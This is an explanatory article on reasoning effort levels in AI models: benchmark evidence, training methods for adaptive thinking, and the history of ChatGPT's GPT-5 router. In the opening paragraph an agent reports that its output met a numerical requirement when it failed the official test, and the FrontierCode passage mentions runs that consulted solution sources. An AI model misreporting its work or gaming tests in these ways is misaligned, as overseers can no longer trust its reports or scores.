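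An agent's opinion of its own work is a poor substitute for an external check. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort level reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test of that requirement. Using another model as the judge may not help much. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without showing them the detailed checks, and four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs.

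A retry also has to be possible. A coding agent can discard its changes and start again, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to an advertiser, so actions with outside effects have to be checked first.

### Web research, computer use and other agent tasks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks, including web research, coding and airline customer service. It compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini with less and more reasoning. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software.

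According to the paper's abstract, reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 comparisons behind that claim include ties. If effort had no effect, half or more of the comparisons would show equal or lower accuracy, so 21 of 36 is weak evidence of harm. It does suggest that these 2025 models often gained nothing from the extra reasoning. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 tokens, so we can infer little from the result about current models at their upper levels.

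The more recent *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) found a clear benefit from higher effort in web-style research. GPT-OSS-20B answered questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, making about 2 searches per question at low effort and more than 26 at high effort. At high effort it found more of the relevant evidence, answered more questions correctly and was less overconfident. But when the documents were in other languages, its accuracy at high effort was only about what it had been at low effort with the original collection. If the search tool often misses the right document, improving the tool may help more than raising the effort level.

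In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, going from low to high effort significantly improved five of ten models and left four about the same. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, a decline too large to dismiss as chance. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the 20-step limit on 92% of its failed attempts. A deployer who raises the effort level should check how often the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or spending, because the limit may be causing the failures.

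Small trials can easily give a misleading ranking of effort levels. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on particle-physics data analysis, with three sessions at each level. Low effort was clearly inadequate, since no session scored more than 11% of what an expert analysis achieved. Medium, high and max averaged 36%, 49% and 38%, but three sessions per level are too few to rank them, because scores at the default setting alone ranged from 8% to 89%. The max sessions cost $69 on average, twice as much as the default ones.

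*Parthenon Law* (2026) tested models at different effort levels on ten legal tasks. GPT-5.5 did best at high effort and got worse at xhigh. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and slightly better still at max. At the highest settings, accuracy on a few legal matters fell to less than half of its medium-effort level, apparently because the model had settled on a wrong approach and kept building on it. Ten tasks are too few to find the best effort level, but such sharp drops in accuracy are worth checking for in any test.

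Sometimes two effort levels give the same result because the model does about the same amount of reasoning at both. *TaxoBench* (2026) ran models at the lowest and highest settings that their services accepted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used an average of 10,182 reasoning tokens at the lowest setting and 10,164 at the highest. Anyone comparing levels should record the token counts before concluding that effort doesn't matter.

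### Where high effort pays

Claude Fable 5 performed much worse at low effort than at max on FrontierCode Diamond, a set of 50 hard programming tasks, according to Anthropic's figures in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026). The score rose from 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while the cost per task rose from $5.35 to $19.00. Max effort is the better choice here unless saving $13.65 per task matters more than a much better chance of usable code.

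FrontierCode is a demanding test of whether extra effort produces useful work. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A submission scores zero if it has any flaw that would stop a maintainer from accepting it, which can include changes to unrelated files. Each model runs five times at every effort level, and the leaderboard shows its score at the best one. A deployer who reads the leaderboard but uses a lower effort level may therefore get much weaker results.

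Some of Fable 5's gain might come from looking up solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. Martin doesn't specify which version Anthropic used.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, higher effort also raised scores, but the benefit levelled off. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort, for $0.30 per question, and about 61% at max, for $2.23. The last step up to max added only about half a point, which is within the benchmark's run-to-run noise, and raised the cost by 46%. Anthropic similarly advises starting at high for Fable 5.2, expecting uneven gains above it, and using xhigh where a test has shown a benefit.

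Too little effort produces errors that are easy to miss. Martin notes that an agent at low effort may answer from the first search result instead of the third, or skip a check it would normally run. Nothing in the answer shows that the agent stopped early. However, a newer model can reduce the need for high effort. On CursorBench, another programming test, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost.

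A small experiment by the software company Latitude suggests that effort matters most when an agent can't check its work. Claude Opus 5 attempted six bugs, three times each, at all five effort levels. When it could run the tests, it succeeded on all 18 attempts at every level, and max effort cost 1.9 times as much as low. Latitude then hid the tests and had it attempt one bug 13 times per level. From low to max, it succeeded 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 times. In the failed runs, the model diagnosed the bug correctly but rewrote a second file and broke something else. The hidden-test results come from a single bug, which Latitude chose because it was the only one in its set on which models had performed differently. A deployer could check the finding by running the same tasks at two effort levels, with and without access to the tests.

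## Models that decide for themselves whether to reason

Agents that picked their own effort level based on a task description did not consistently do better than agents assigned a level at random. Researchers have had more success training models to make the simpler choice of whether to write a reasoning trace at all.

A prompt alone can make a model skip reasoning on some problems, but it doesn't make the model choose those problems well. In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues added three dots after the marker that opens the reasoning section. Small open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output then sometimes closed the section at once and sometimes reasoned at length, but they skipped reasoning about as often on hard problems as on easy ones. To choose better, a model needs feedback on when skipping reasoning made its answer wrong.

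### A bonus for answering directly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, give that feedback through reinforcement learning. They want the model to answer directly as often as it can without becoming less accurate:

$$\max_{\theta}\; P_{\theta}(\text{direct}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{accuracy}_{\theta} \ge \text{accuracy}_{\text{ref}}$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and "ref" is the original model, which always reasons. To train towards this goal, they turn the condition into a score for each response *y* to a question *x*:

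$$A(x, y) = \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is direct}\} + R(x, y) - \bar{R}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

*R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\bar{R}_{\text{ref}}$ is the share of the original model's 16 earlier attempts at the same question that were right. A direct response also earns the bonus δ, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

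The original model almost never answers directly, so at the start of training there are almost no direct responses to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token. Half of the 16 responses to each question begin with the marker that ends reasoning, and half begin with a word such as "Alright" that leads into a trace. Without this step, the model never learned to skip reasoning. *Ada-RS* (2026), a study of tool calls, similarly reports that simple training on pairs of better and worse responses left Qwen3-8B reasoning every time.

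Two of the test problems show what the model learns. In the easy one, a car travelling at 70 miles per hour passes another travelling at 60, and the model has to say how far apart they are two hours later. The hard one, from AIME 2024, asks for the largest possible real part of $(75+117i)z + (96+144i)/z$, where *z* is a complex number with $|z| = 4$. The table applies the scoring rule to training problems like these, with invented accuracies, and adds a problem that the model can't solve in either mode:

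| | Like the cars | Like the AIME problem | Beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's accuracy | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy with a trace | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Accuracy when direct | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Average score with a trace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score when direct | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.05 |

On problems like the cars, both modes are always right, so the bonus favours answering directly. On problems like the AIME one, answering directly lowers accuracy by 25 points, which a bonus worth 5 can't offset. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the car problem directly in 222 tokens, compared with the original's 3,303. It reasoned through the AIME problem in 3,743 tokens, almost as many as the original's 3,771. Both models got both answers right (20 miles and 540).

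The saving on the cars was unusually large, since the original averaged only 682 tokens on that set of problems. These are the averages for the same model:

| | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly after training | 99.6% | 76.6% | 6.3% |
| Accuracy, before and after | 87.9%, 91.0% | 90.2%, 92.0% | 53.5%, 55.6% |
| Tokens, before and after | 682, 309 | 3,674, 1,875 | 10,306, 8,599 |

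A direct answer does not always mean that the question was easy. As the last column of the scoring table shows, the rule favours a direct answer even when the model fails in both modes, because reasoning would add expense without correcting the answer. This may partly explain why the smaller model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 40.4% of its AIME attempts directly but got only 31.0% of all attempts right.

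### How the bonus sets the price of an error

Despite the way Zhang and colleagues first state their goal, the finished rule does not hold accuracy at the reference level. It allows the model to give up as much as δ in accuracy on a question in exchange for a direct answer. With the smaller model, they tried several values:

| δ | Change in average accuracy | Change in response length | AIME attempts answered directly | AIME accuracy |
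|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 points | −32.8% | 0.2% | 34.8% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 points | −53.0% | 40.4% | 31.0% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 points | −64.5% | 83.5% | 26.7% |

The original model scored 29.4% on AIME, so at the largest bonus accuracy did fall below the reference.

The trained model reasons when P(helped) − P(hurt) is greater than δ, which is the decision rule from the first section with *V* and *C* both set to 1 and *T* set to δ. A developer who trains a model this way has therefore already decided that all errors are equally bad and that a trace is justified only if it raises expected accuracy by more than about five points. A deployer for whom one missed emergency outweighs many false alarms would want different weights, but can change them after training only through whatever effort setting the vendor offers.

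The accuracy gains also may not come entirely from learning when to reason. When δ was 0, the smaller model reasoned on nearly every AIME attempt and still improved by more than five points, so at least part of the gain came from extra practice at mathematics. A fairer baseline is a model with similar training that always reasons.

The ability to choose when to reason generalized to other subjects to some extent. The larger model, trained only on mathematics, answered 16% of questions directly on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its responses became about a third shorter, and its accuracy rose only from 63.4% to 63.6%. Answering every question directly would have lowered the original model's accuracy by 12 points.

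### AutoThink, AdaCtrl and ASRR

Tu and colleagues build their AutoThink method on the three dots. The dots already produce a mixture of traces and direct answers, so training does not need to force the first token. A right answer earns 2 points if direct and 1 with a trace, while a wrong one earns −1 if direct and 0 with a trace. To stop the model from using only one mode, an early stage of training cuts the reward for whichever mode has become too common. A later stage favours short right answers.

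These points imply a different trade-off from AdaptThink's. If the model is right with probability $p_d$ when direct and $p_t$ with a trace, the average rewards are $3p_d - 1$ and $p_t$, so answering directly pays when

$$p_d > \frac{1 + p_t}{3}$$

If reasoning would succeed 90% of the time, a direct answer needs only a 63% chance of being right for the rule to prefer it. If neither mode can succeed, the rule prefers reasoning, whereas AdaptThink would skip it. The final length stage changes these thresholds somewhat.

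AutoThink halved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's token use across five mathematics benchmarks and raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7%. Tu and colleagues also applied it to DeepScaleR, a version of that model already trained with extensive reinforcement learning. It cut DeepScaleR's token use by 16%, but accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.7%, which supports the suspicion that some of the gains elsewhere come from training in general.

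*AdaCtrl* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its choice by starting each response with the tag "[Easy]" or "[Hard]", which a user can override by supplying the tag. When asked for the base-2 logarithm of 64, the model correctly answered 6 in three responses, using 252 and 386 tokens in the two tagged easy and 1,144 in the one tagged hard. Training rewards the model for correct answers, for brevity on questions it tags easy, and for tags that match how often its sampled attempts succeed. The tag therefore reflects how hard a question is for this model, which the first section distinguished from how much the model benefits from reasoning. A problem that the model always fails counts as hard and gets a long trace, even if the extra reasoning doesn't help.

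The third method starts from a problem that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *When to Continue Thinking*. When they gave models a phrase declaring that thinking was finished, without training them to follow it, the models often resumed reasoning in the answer itself. This happened in 42.6% of attempts on AIME 2024 and 9.4% on the easier MATH500. Adding the phrase also cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 77.0% to 59.3%.

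Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning (ASRR) keeps the phrase in place and trains the model to resume reasoning when a problem requires it. A length penalty applies only once the model's accuracy on a group of responses passes a threshold, so the model isn't pushed to be brief on problems it still gets wrong. After training, the model reached 76.7% accuracy and used a quarter fewer tokens than the always-reasoning model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. It resumed reasoning on 81.5% of AIME attempts and 0.3% of school problems. Of these results, this is the clearest evidence that a model can learn to skip reasoning with little loss of accuracy, though only on mathematics and in small models.

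### Predicting whether repeated attempts would agree

A developer can also add a small predictor without changing the model's weights. In *Adaptive Thinking*, Li, Hou and colleagues built one called Sonata around self-consistency, the extent to which repeated attempts at a question reach the same answer. They found that questions with low agreement were the ones that needed extended reasoning.

Measuring agreement directly requires many attempts at each request, so Sonata predicts it instead. It trains a small network on questions for which the agreement among the model's attempts is already known. The network learns to predict that agreement from the numbers in the model's last layer when the model has just finished reading the question. In use, the network runs once before any reasoning begins, and requests with low predicted agreement get a larger thinking budget. The network adds less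 than a thousandth to the computation.

Sonata cut thinking tokens by 20% to 60% at the same accuracy on models including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, so customers of a closed model can't add it.

*DART* (2026) describes a version that needs no such access. The model writes two direct drafts, and the system accepts the answer if they match. If they differ, the model reasons, with a budget that depends on how uncertain the drafts were. This works best when a program can check whether two answers are equivalent, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters.

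Agreement is a risky stand-in for correctness in either design. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a trick question on 90% of its direct attempts. Two independent drafts will then agree on that answer 81% of the time, and *DART* would release it without reasoning. Agreement checks are most likely to miss the requests that the model consistently gets wrong, which are also the ones that reasoning might have corrected.

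### How released models learn effort levels

Released models usually pair the model's own judgement with a setting that someone else controls. Raschka has compared how several open models learned theirs.

A line in GPT-OSS's system prompt sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and the model has learned to associate each word with a typical amount of reasoning. The same line would not work in a model without this training. OpenAI has not published the training method, but Raschka suspects it combined example responses at each level with reinforcement learning that used a different length penalty for each.

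When Qwen3's reasoning trace reaches the limit set by its thinking budget, the software cuts it off, inserts an instruction to stop thinking, and lets the model answer from the unfinished trace. Qwen's developers never trained it to do this, but the ability appeared after they trained it on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra specifically for such interruptions, using traces cut at random points and followed by the original answers.

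DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of DeepSeek-V4's three modes: no reasoning trace, high and max. The max specialist had a higher length limit and a smaller penalty for length than the high one. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour, so the setting a customer picks determines which specialist the model imitates.

Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 in a similar way, with nine specialists covering three effort levels in each of three kinds of work. It set a token budget for each training problem and lowered the budget to produce the lower effort levels. On simple problems with checkable answers, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that went over budget scored −1. A right answer that ran slightly over therefore scored worse than a wrong answer within the limit. These rewards train a model to stop and guess when it is about to run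 out of tokens, which works well for easy requests but badly for those that need more reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model with max effort as the default and the lower levels to follow.

Inkling, from Thinking Machines, takes a number instead of a word. The company has not disclosed its exact reward, but Raschka infers that it subtracts a cost for each token, which would give something like

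$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \lambda(e)\,n$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and λ(*e*) is the cost per token at effort *e*. Suppose λ is 0.0001 at low effort and 0.00001 at high effort. Another 1,000 tokens then pay off at low effort only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points, but at high effort a gain of just over 1 point is enough.

These recipes reduce the penalty for reasoning or allow more of it, and training reinforces the habits that raise the average reward across its problems. None of them rewards the model specifically for doing better at high effort than at low effort on the same request. On a particular request, the extra text may mislead the model, as it did with the apple and the orange. Chance also plays a part, as it did with the coding agents. Low effort can succeed on a request where high effort fails, even if high effort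 was more likely to succeed.

Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, part of the documentation for Inkling, says that higher effort values generally encourage more reasoning but don't guarantee a longer or more accurate response on every sample. Setting the effort to 0.0 discourages reasoning but doesn't prevent it. The company recommends comparing several samples or a benchmark average rather than judging an effort level from one response.

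### Claude's adaptive thinking

According to Anthropic, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort and reasons most readily and deeply at max effort. But it decides on each request whether to reason, so even max effort doesn't guarantee a reasoning trace.

In an agent, a model that decides for itself whether to reason typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a user's message. It may do none in later requests that only process tool results, even at xhigh and max. It also tends to think less per request as the conversation grows. For example, an agent might plan a refund carefully, look up the order, and find in the last tool result that the customer has already been repaid. The model is less likely to reason at that step, even though the result contains the most important fact.

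Developers can counter this through prompt wording. Anthropic suggests appending "Please think hard before responding." to messages that warrant it, and "Answer directly without deliberating." to routine ones. An agent's software could add the first phrase before any irreversible action. The wording can matter, and on Claude Haiku 5.5 the second phrase does not reliably reduce thinking. Anthropic therefore advises developers to test such phrases on a sample of their own traffic and compare how often the model thinks, along with tokens, delay and answer quality. Each response lists its thinking tokens separately, so developers can easily count how many responses involved thinking.

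Because reasoning counts toward the output cap, a long trace can also cut the answer off. Developers can detect this from the response's stop reason, which shows that it reached the token limit. Raising the cap is the right remedy if the request needed the reasoning, and lowering the effort is better if it didn't. In an agent, the cap applies to each request, so it doesn't limit the cost of the whole task.

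Changing the effort level partway through a conversation can prevent Anthropic's service from reusing input it has already processed and cached, because the service writes the effort level into the prompt. In Anthropic's example, a script sends Claude Opus 5.5 the opening of a novel and asks three questions about it. The second request reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. For the third, the script lowers the effort from medium to low, and the service reads nothing from the cache and has to store all 3,546 tokens again.

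A developer who lowers effort for one easy step of a long agent task might therefore spend more on reprocessing the history than they save on reasoning. Developers can keep the earlier cache intact by steering with a phrase in the latest message or, on models that support it, by using a beta setting that changes the effort for a single message.

### Checking whether the controls work

Turning thinking off removes the separate trace, but a model can still work through the problem in its visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reasoning remained in six models under several controls. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text around each answer contained an actual step of inference, such as a calculation or an elimination. People who labelled a sample of responses agreed with its judgments 98.8% of the time on average.

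With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed a reasoning step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Disabling thinking does not tell a model to leave out its working, and many users want to see it, so this figure is less of a problem than it seems. In a stricter test, models were told to give only the answer. Across the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, this instruction raised the share of open-ended responses containing nothing but the answer from near zero to only about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

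The models followed the instructions more often when the question supplied the possible answers. Visible inference was least common on yes-or-no questions and most common on open-ended ones, and this pattern held when the researchers rewrote the same questions in different formats. Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions stayed fairly stable under the stricter instructions.

Turning thinking off and asking for only the answer are separate decisions for a deployer. An invoice tool with thinking off may still add up the lines correctly because it writes the sums in its reply. If someone later adds "return only the total" to tidy the output, the tool may stop writing out the sums and become less accurate, even though the thinking setting hasn't changed. Lei and colleagues measured only visible text, so their results don't show how much computation happens inside the network.

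The opposite check is whether asking for more reasoning produces it. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave Claude Opus 5 a set of 18 dilemmas, such as a choice between consistency and mercy, and required a single letter as the answer. They ran each dilemma 40 times at every effort level:

| Effort level | Prompts that drew visible reasoning |
|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 720 (0%) |
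| Medium | 0 of 720 (0%) |
| High | 24 of 720 (3.3%) |
| Xhigh | 81 of 720 (11.2%) |
| Max | 157 of 720 (21.8%) |

The setting clearly worked, but even at max the model answered nearly four in five prompts without a visible reasoning trace. Its choices hardly changed from one level to the next. These dilemmas have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether skipping reasoning was wise. It also measured only how often the model reasoned, not for how long.

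Other details of the set-up mattered at least as much as the effort level. When Won and colleagues ran the same dilemmas at max effort in Korean and set adaptive thinking explicitly, Opus 5 reasoned on 68.3% of prompts. Both the language and the configuration had changed, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. In the same set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned on 17.6% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 5 on 83.1%. The rate also varied sharply between questions for a single model. Opus 4.8 reasoned in 32 of 40 runs on one dilemma and in none on nine others. A deployer who changes the model, the language or the prompt should count the reasoning traces again, even if the effort setting stays the same.

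## ChatGPT's router, from launch to partial withdrawal

With adaptive thinking, the model that answers a request also decides whether to reason about it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, a separate router made that decision instead. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, and most of them had never chosen a reasoning model.

### Two models under one name

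OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists several models under the name GPT-5, though Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed it was a single model. The router chose mainly between gpt-5-main, a fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that succeeded o3. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each took over.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent. A user could get the reasoning model by typing "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

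The signals from users probably reveal unnecessary reasoning more readily than missing reasoning. Suppose someone asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper over two years, and the fast model leaves out a set-up fee. A user who doesn't check the sum has no reason to switch models and may rate the answer highly. But anyone can notice a 30-second wait for a simple answer. Measured correctness can counter this bias, though only on questions with known answers. At launch, only paying users had a menu for switching models, so the signal from switching came mostly from them. OpenAI did not disclose the router's architecture, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI.

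The choice of model affected accuracy and safety. On SimpleQA without web search, gpt-5-main answered 46% of questions correctly and gpt-5-thinking 55%. In OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks on requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main avoided an unsafe response 93.4% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 99.5%. These were different models, so the gaps may not be due to the reasoning trace alone. Switching between them could also change the tone of a conversation.

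### The launch-day failure

The router malfunctioned on launch day, according to AINews' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been out of action for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. He said OpenAI was adjusting the router's decision boundary, the point at which it chose reasoning. He also promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on thinking manually.

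According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI added a menu with three modes on August 12: Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto kept the router, while the other two let users bypass it. OpenAI recommended Auto for most people. It also gave Plus subscribers 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking and put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paid users.

Fortune reported that many critics blamed the router for the backlash against GPT-5, but several other things had changed at the same time. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, o3 and other models, some of which users had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners. On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5's personality warmer because users had found it too reserved. A more accurate router would not have fixed either problem. The router also can't explain complaints from developers who used the API (the interface through which software calls a model), because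 they called the thinking model directly.

The backlash is therefore weak evidence against routing in general. But the outage does show a practical risk, because when a router fails, users see only that the answers are worse and blame the model.

### The two errors a router can make

A router can skip reasoning when it would help or use it when it would hurt. The router has to choose before there is any answer to examine, unlike a system that retries after a failed check.

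Consider an invented workload of 1,000 requests. Reasoning helps 200 of them, hurts 50 and makes no difference to the other 750. The router catches 80% of the helped requests but also triggers reasoning on 30% of the others. The net gain in right answers, *G*, and the number of reasoning traces, *N*, are

$$G = rH - fK, \qquad N = rH + f(K + U)$$

where *H*, *K* and *U* are the numbers of helped, hurt and unaffected requests, *r* is the share of helped requests that the router catches, and *f* is the share of the others on which it triggers. The router corrects 160 answers and spoils 15, for a gain of 145. It also reasons on 225 requests where this makes no difference, which brings the total to 400 traces.

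| Per 1,000 requests | Never reason | Router | Always reason | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 160 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors introduced | 0 | 15 | 50 | 0 |
| Net gain in right answers | 0 | 145 | 150 | 200 |

Reasoning every time produces five more right answers than the router but takes 600 more traces, or 120 for each additional right answer. If a trace adds 20 seconds, users wait a total of 40 more minutes for each additional right answer. Few companies would accept this in a live chat. For an overnight job, the wait hardly matters, so the comparison depends on the price of the tokens. At two cents per trace, each additional right answer costs $2.40, which may be a bargain if a person would otherwise have to find and fix the error.

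When errors have serious consequences, the type of error matters. For the message-sorting tool in the first section, preventing one missed emergency is worth as much as avoiding five false alarms. If a false alarm counts as one unit, the router is worth 160 × 5 − 15 = 785 units and always reasoning is worth 200 × 5 − 50 = 950. The 40 emergencies the router misses are a strong argument for reasoning every time in this case.

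Suppose instead that each error reasoning introduces, such as a wrongly promised refund, does five times as much harm as each error it corrects. Counting a corrected error as one unit, the router is worth 160 − 15 × 5 = 85 units. Always reasoning is worth 200 − 50 × 5 = −50 units, so the company would do better never to use reasoning than to use it every time, even if the traces were free and instant.

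A developer can also trade one error for the other by moving the decision boundary. Many routers work by giving each request a score and choosing reasoning when the score is high enough. Three possible boundaries for the same invented workload show the effect:

| Boundary | Helped requests caught | Other requests triggered | Net gain | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 95 | 180 |
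| Original | 80% | 30% | 145 | 400 |
| Loose | 95% | 60% | 160 | 670 |

The loose boundary gains more right answers than always reasoning, with a third fewer traces, because it still avoids reasoning in 20 of the 50 cases where reasoning hurts. But moving from the original boundary to the loose one takes 18 more traces per additional right answer, compared with about 4 for moving from strict to original. OpenAI has not published the error rates of ChatGPT's router, so outsiders can't tell how good its boundary was before or after Altman's adjustment.

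The example also assumes that the router triggers no more often on requests that reasoning hurts than on those it doesn't affect. This may be too favorable to a router that triggers on complexity. The apple-and-orange questions looked complicated because of their irrelevant numbers, which also misled the models when they reasoned. If the original router triggered on 80% of the requests that reasoning hurts, its gain would fall from 145 to 120. It would then be a poor substitute for always reasoning unless delay or cost mattered.

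### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI also began to use the router for safety. For example, when part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT sent that part to a reasoning model, as OpenAI confirmed in its notes for October 3. The company expected reasoning models to respond more helpfully in these conversations. More generally, according to the system card, reasoning helps a model follow specific safety guidelines and resist attempts to bypass them.

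A missed case here could do serious harm, which justifies a low threshold, but that also produces more false triggers. Someone who describes a sad novel or mentions a death from years ago might get a different model mid-conversation.

Users objected mainly to losing control over which model answered. Some had chosen GPT-4o, often on a paid plan, and found that ChatGPT was sending emotional messages to another model without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch was temporary and applied to individual messages, and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. However, users would have to suspect a switch before they thought to ask. A visible label on each rerouted answer would have met this objection without weakening the safeguard, though it might have made people in distress feel singled out.

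On October 3, OpenAI switched these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, for users who had selected Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that people in distress would get a useful response sooner. OpenAI had updated Instant with guidance from mental health experts and reported that it now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on these conversations.

OpenAI gave no figures for this comparison. If the comparison was right, the change was sensible, because reasoning that no longer improves an answer only delays it. A router built around an older pair of models can become outdated whenever one of them improves. But the change did not address the complaint about choice, since ChatGPT could still override a user's choice of GPT-4o.

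### The withdrawal for Free and Go users

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, it removed automatic switching to reasoning for users on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Users on higher plans kept automatic switching.

OpenAI gave one reason, "to maximize choice", which is only partly convincing. According to the same announcement, users could still select Thinking, so this option was not new. They gained a default that would not make them wait for reasoning they hadn't requested, but they could no longer leave the decision to ChatGPT.

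WIRED reported other likely motives, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* also discusses. Reasoning models cost more to run and can take minutes to answer. WIRED cited Altman's figures from soon after the launch, which showed that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. It also cited an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

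OpenAI did not give cost or lost usage as a reason, and a single unnamed source is limited evidence. The change fits a concern about cost, because it affected only users who paid little or nothing. But it also fits a concern about slow responses, if people with casual questions are less patient than people who pay for help with harder work.

A router's efficiency also depends on how often reasoning helps. Suppose free users mostly ask everyday questions, so that out of 1,000 requests, reasoning helps 20, hurts 10 and makes no difference to 970. The router from the earlier example still uses reasoning on 80% of the requests where it helps and 30% of the others. It now corrects 16 answers, spoils 3 and uses 310 traces. That is about 24 traces for each net correct answer gained, compared with fewer than 3 in the original workload, although the router sorts requests just as accurately.

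Leaving the choice to users also has a drawback, because few people use the option. Before the router, fewer than one free user in a hundred used a reasoning model on a typical day. If people chose reasoning for 10 of the 1,000 requests in the first example, they could gain at most 10 right answers, while the imperfect router gained 145. Free users who never open the menu may get worse answers to the occasional question about a medicine or a contract, and they have no easy way to notice.

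The Decoder argued that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. That lesson would help with hard questions, but models did worse on some tasks described in earlier sections when they reasoned longer. It would be more useful to teach users which kinds of request are worth the wait.

### From a router to a slider

Before the withdrawal, OpenAI had already given paying users more control over how long the model reasoned. In September 2025, it added a choice between Standard and Extended thinking for Plus and Business users, and two further levels, Light and Heavy, for Pro users. OpenAI made Standard the default because some people had complained about the wait. Plus users had previously had Extended, so those who didn't change the setting got less reasoning than before.

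The amount of reasoning behind a named level can also change after someone has chosen it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Standard and Light because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The update accidentally reduced Extended too, so people who had chosen extra reasoning got less than before until OpenAI restored it on February 4. OpenAI also warned, as Anthropic does about its effort levels, that thinking times are not directly comparable between models.

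During the rest of 2026, OpenAI gradually replaced the router with manual controls:

| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| March 17 | The menu offers Instant, Thinking and Pro, and automatic switching becomes an option under "Configure" |
| June 10 | Thinking levels become Medium, High and Extra High, and Light disappears |
| August 6 | Plus and Pro users get a slider for the amount of thinking, and OpenAI announces a Think button for Free and Go |
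| September 14 | OpenAI retires automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro |
| October 7 | GPT-6 begins to reach paid users, with a single model behind every level from Instant to Extra High |

Until September, ChatGPT could switch a Plus or Pro user from Instant to Thinking for a complex request. If the reasoning was brief, the app might not show a trace, according to OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5. When the user selected Thinking directly, the app showed even a short trace. A user comparing the two modes could therefore have mistaken a reasoned answer for a direct one.

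When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to combine its fast and reasoning models into one. GPT-6 largely does this for paid users in ordinary chat. GPT-6 Sol handles the Instant, Medium, High and Extra High levels, while the Pro option uses GPT-6 Astra. Users can now switch among these four levels without changing models, which should make the tone more consistent. But in this version of ChatGPT, users choose the level themselves, whereas OpenAI originally planned for the system to select when to use reasoning.

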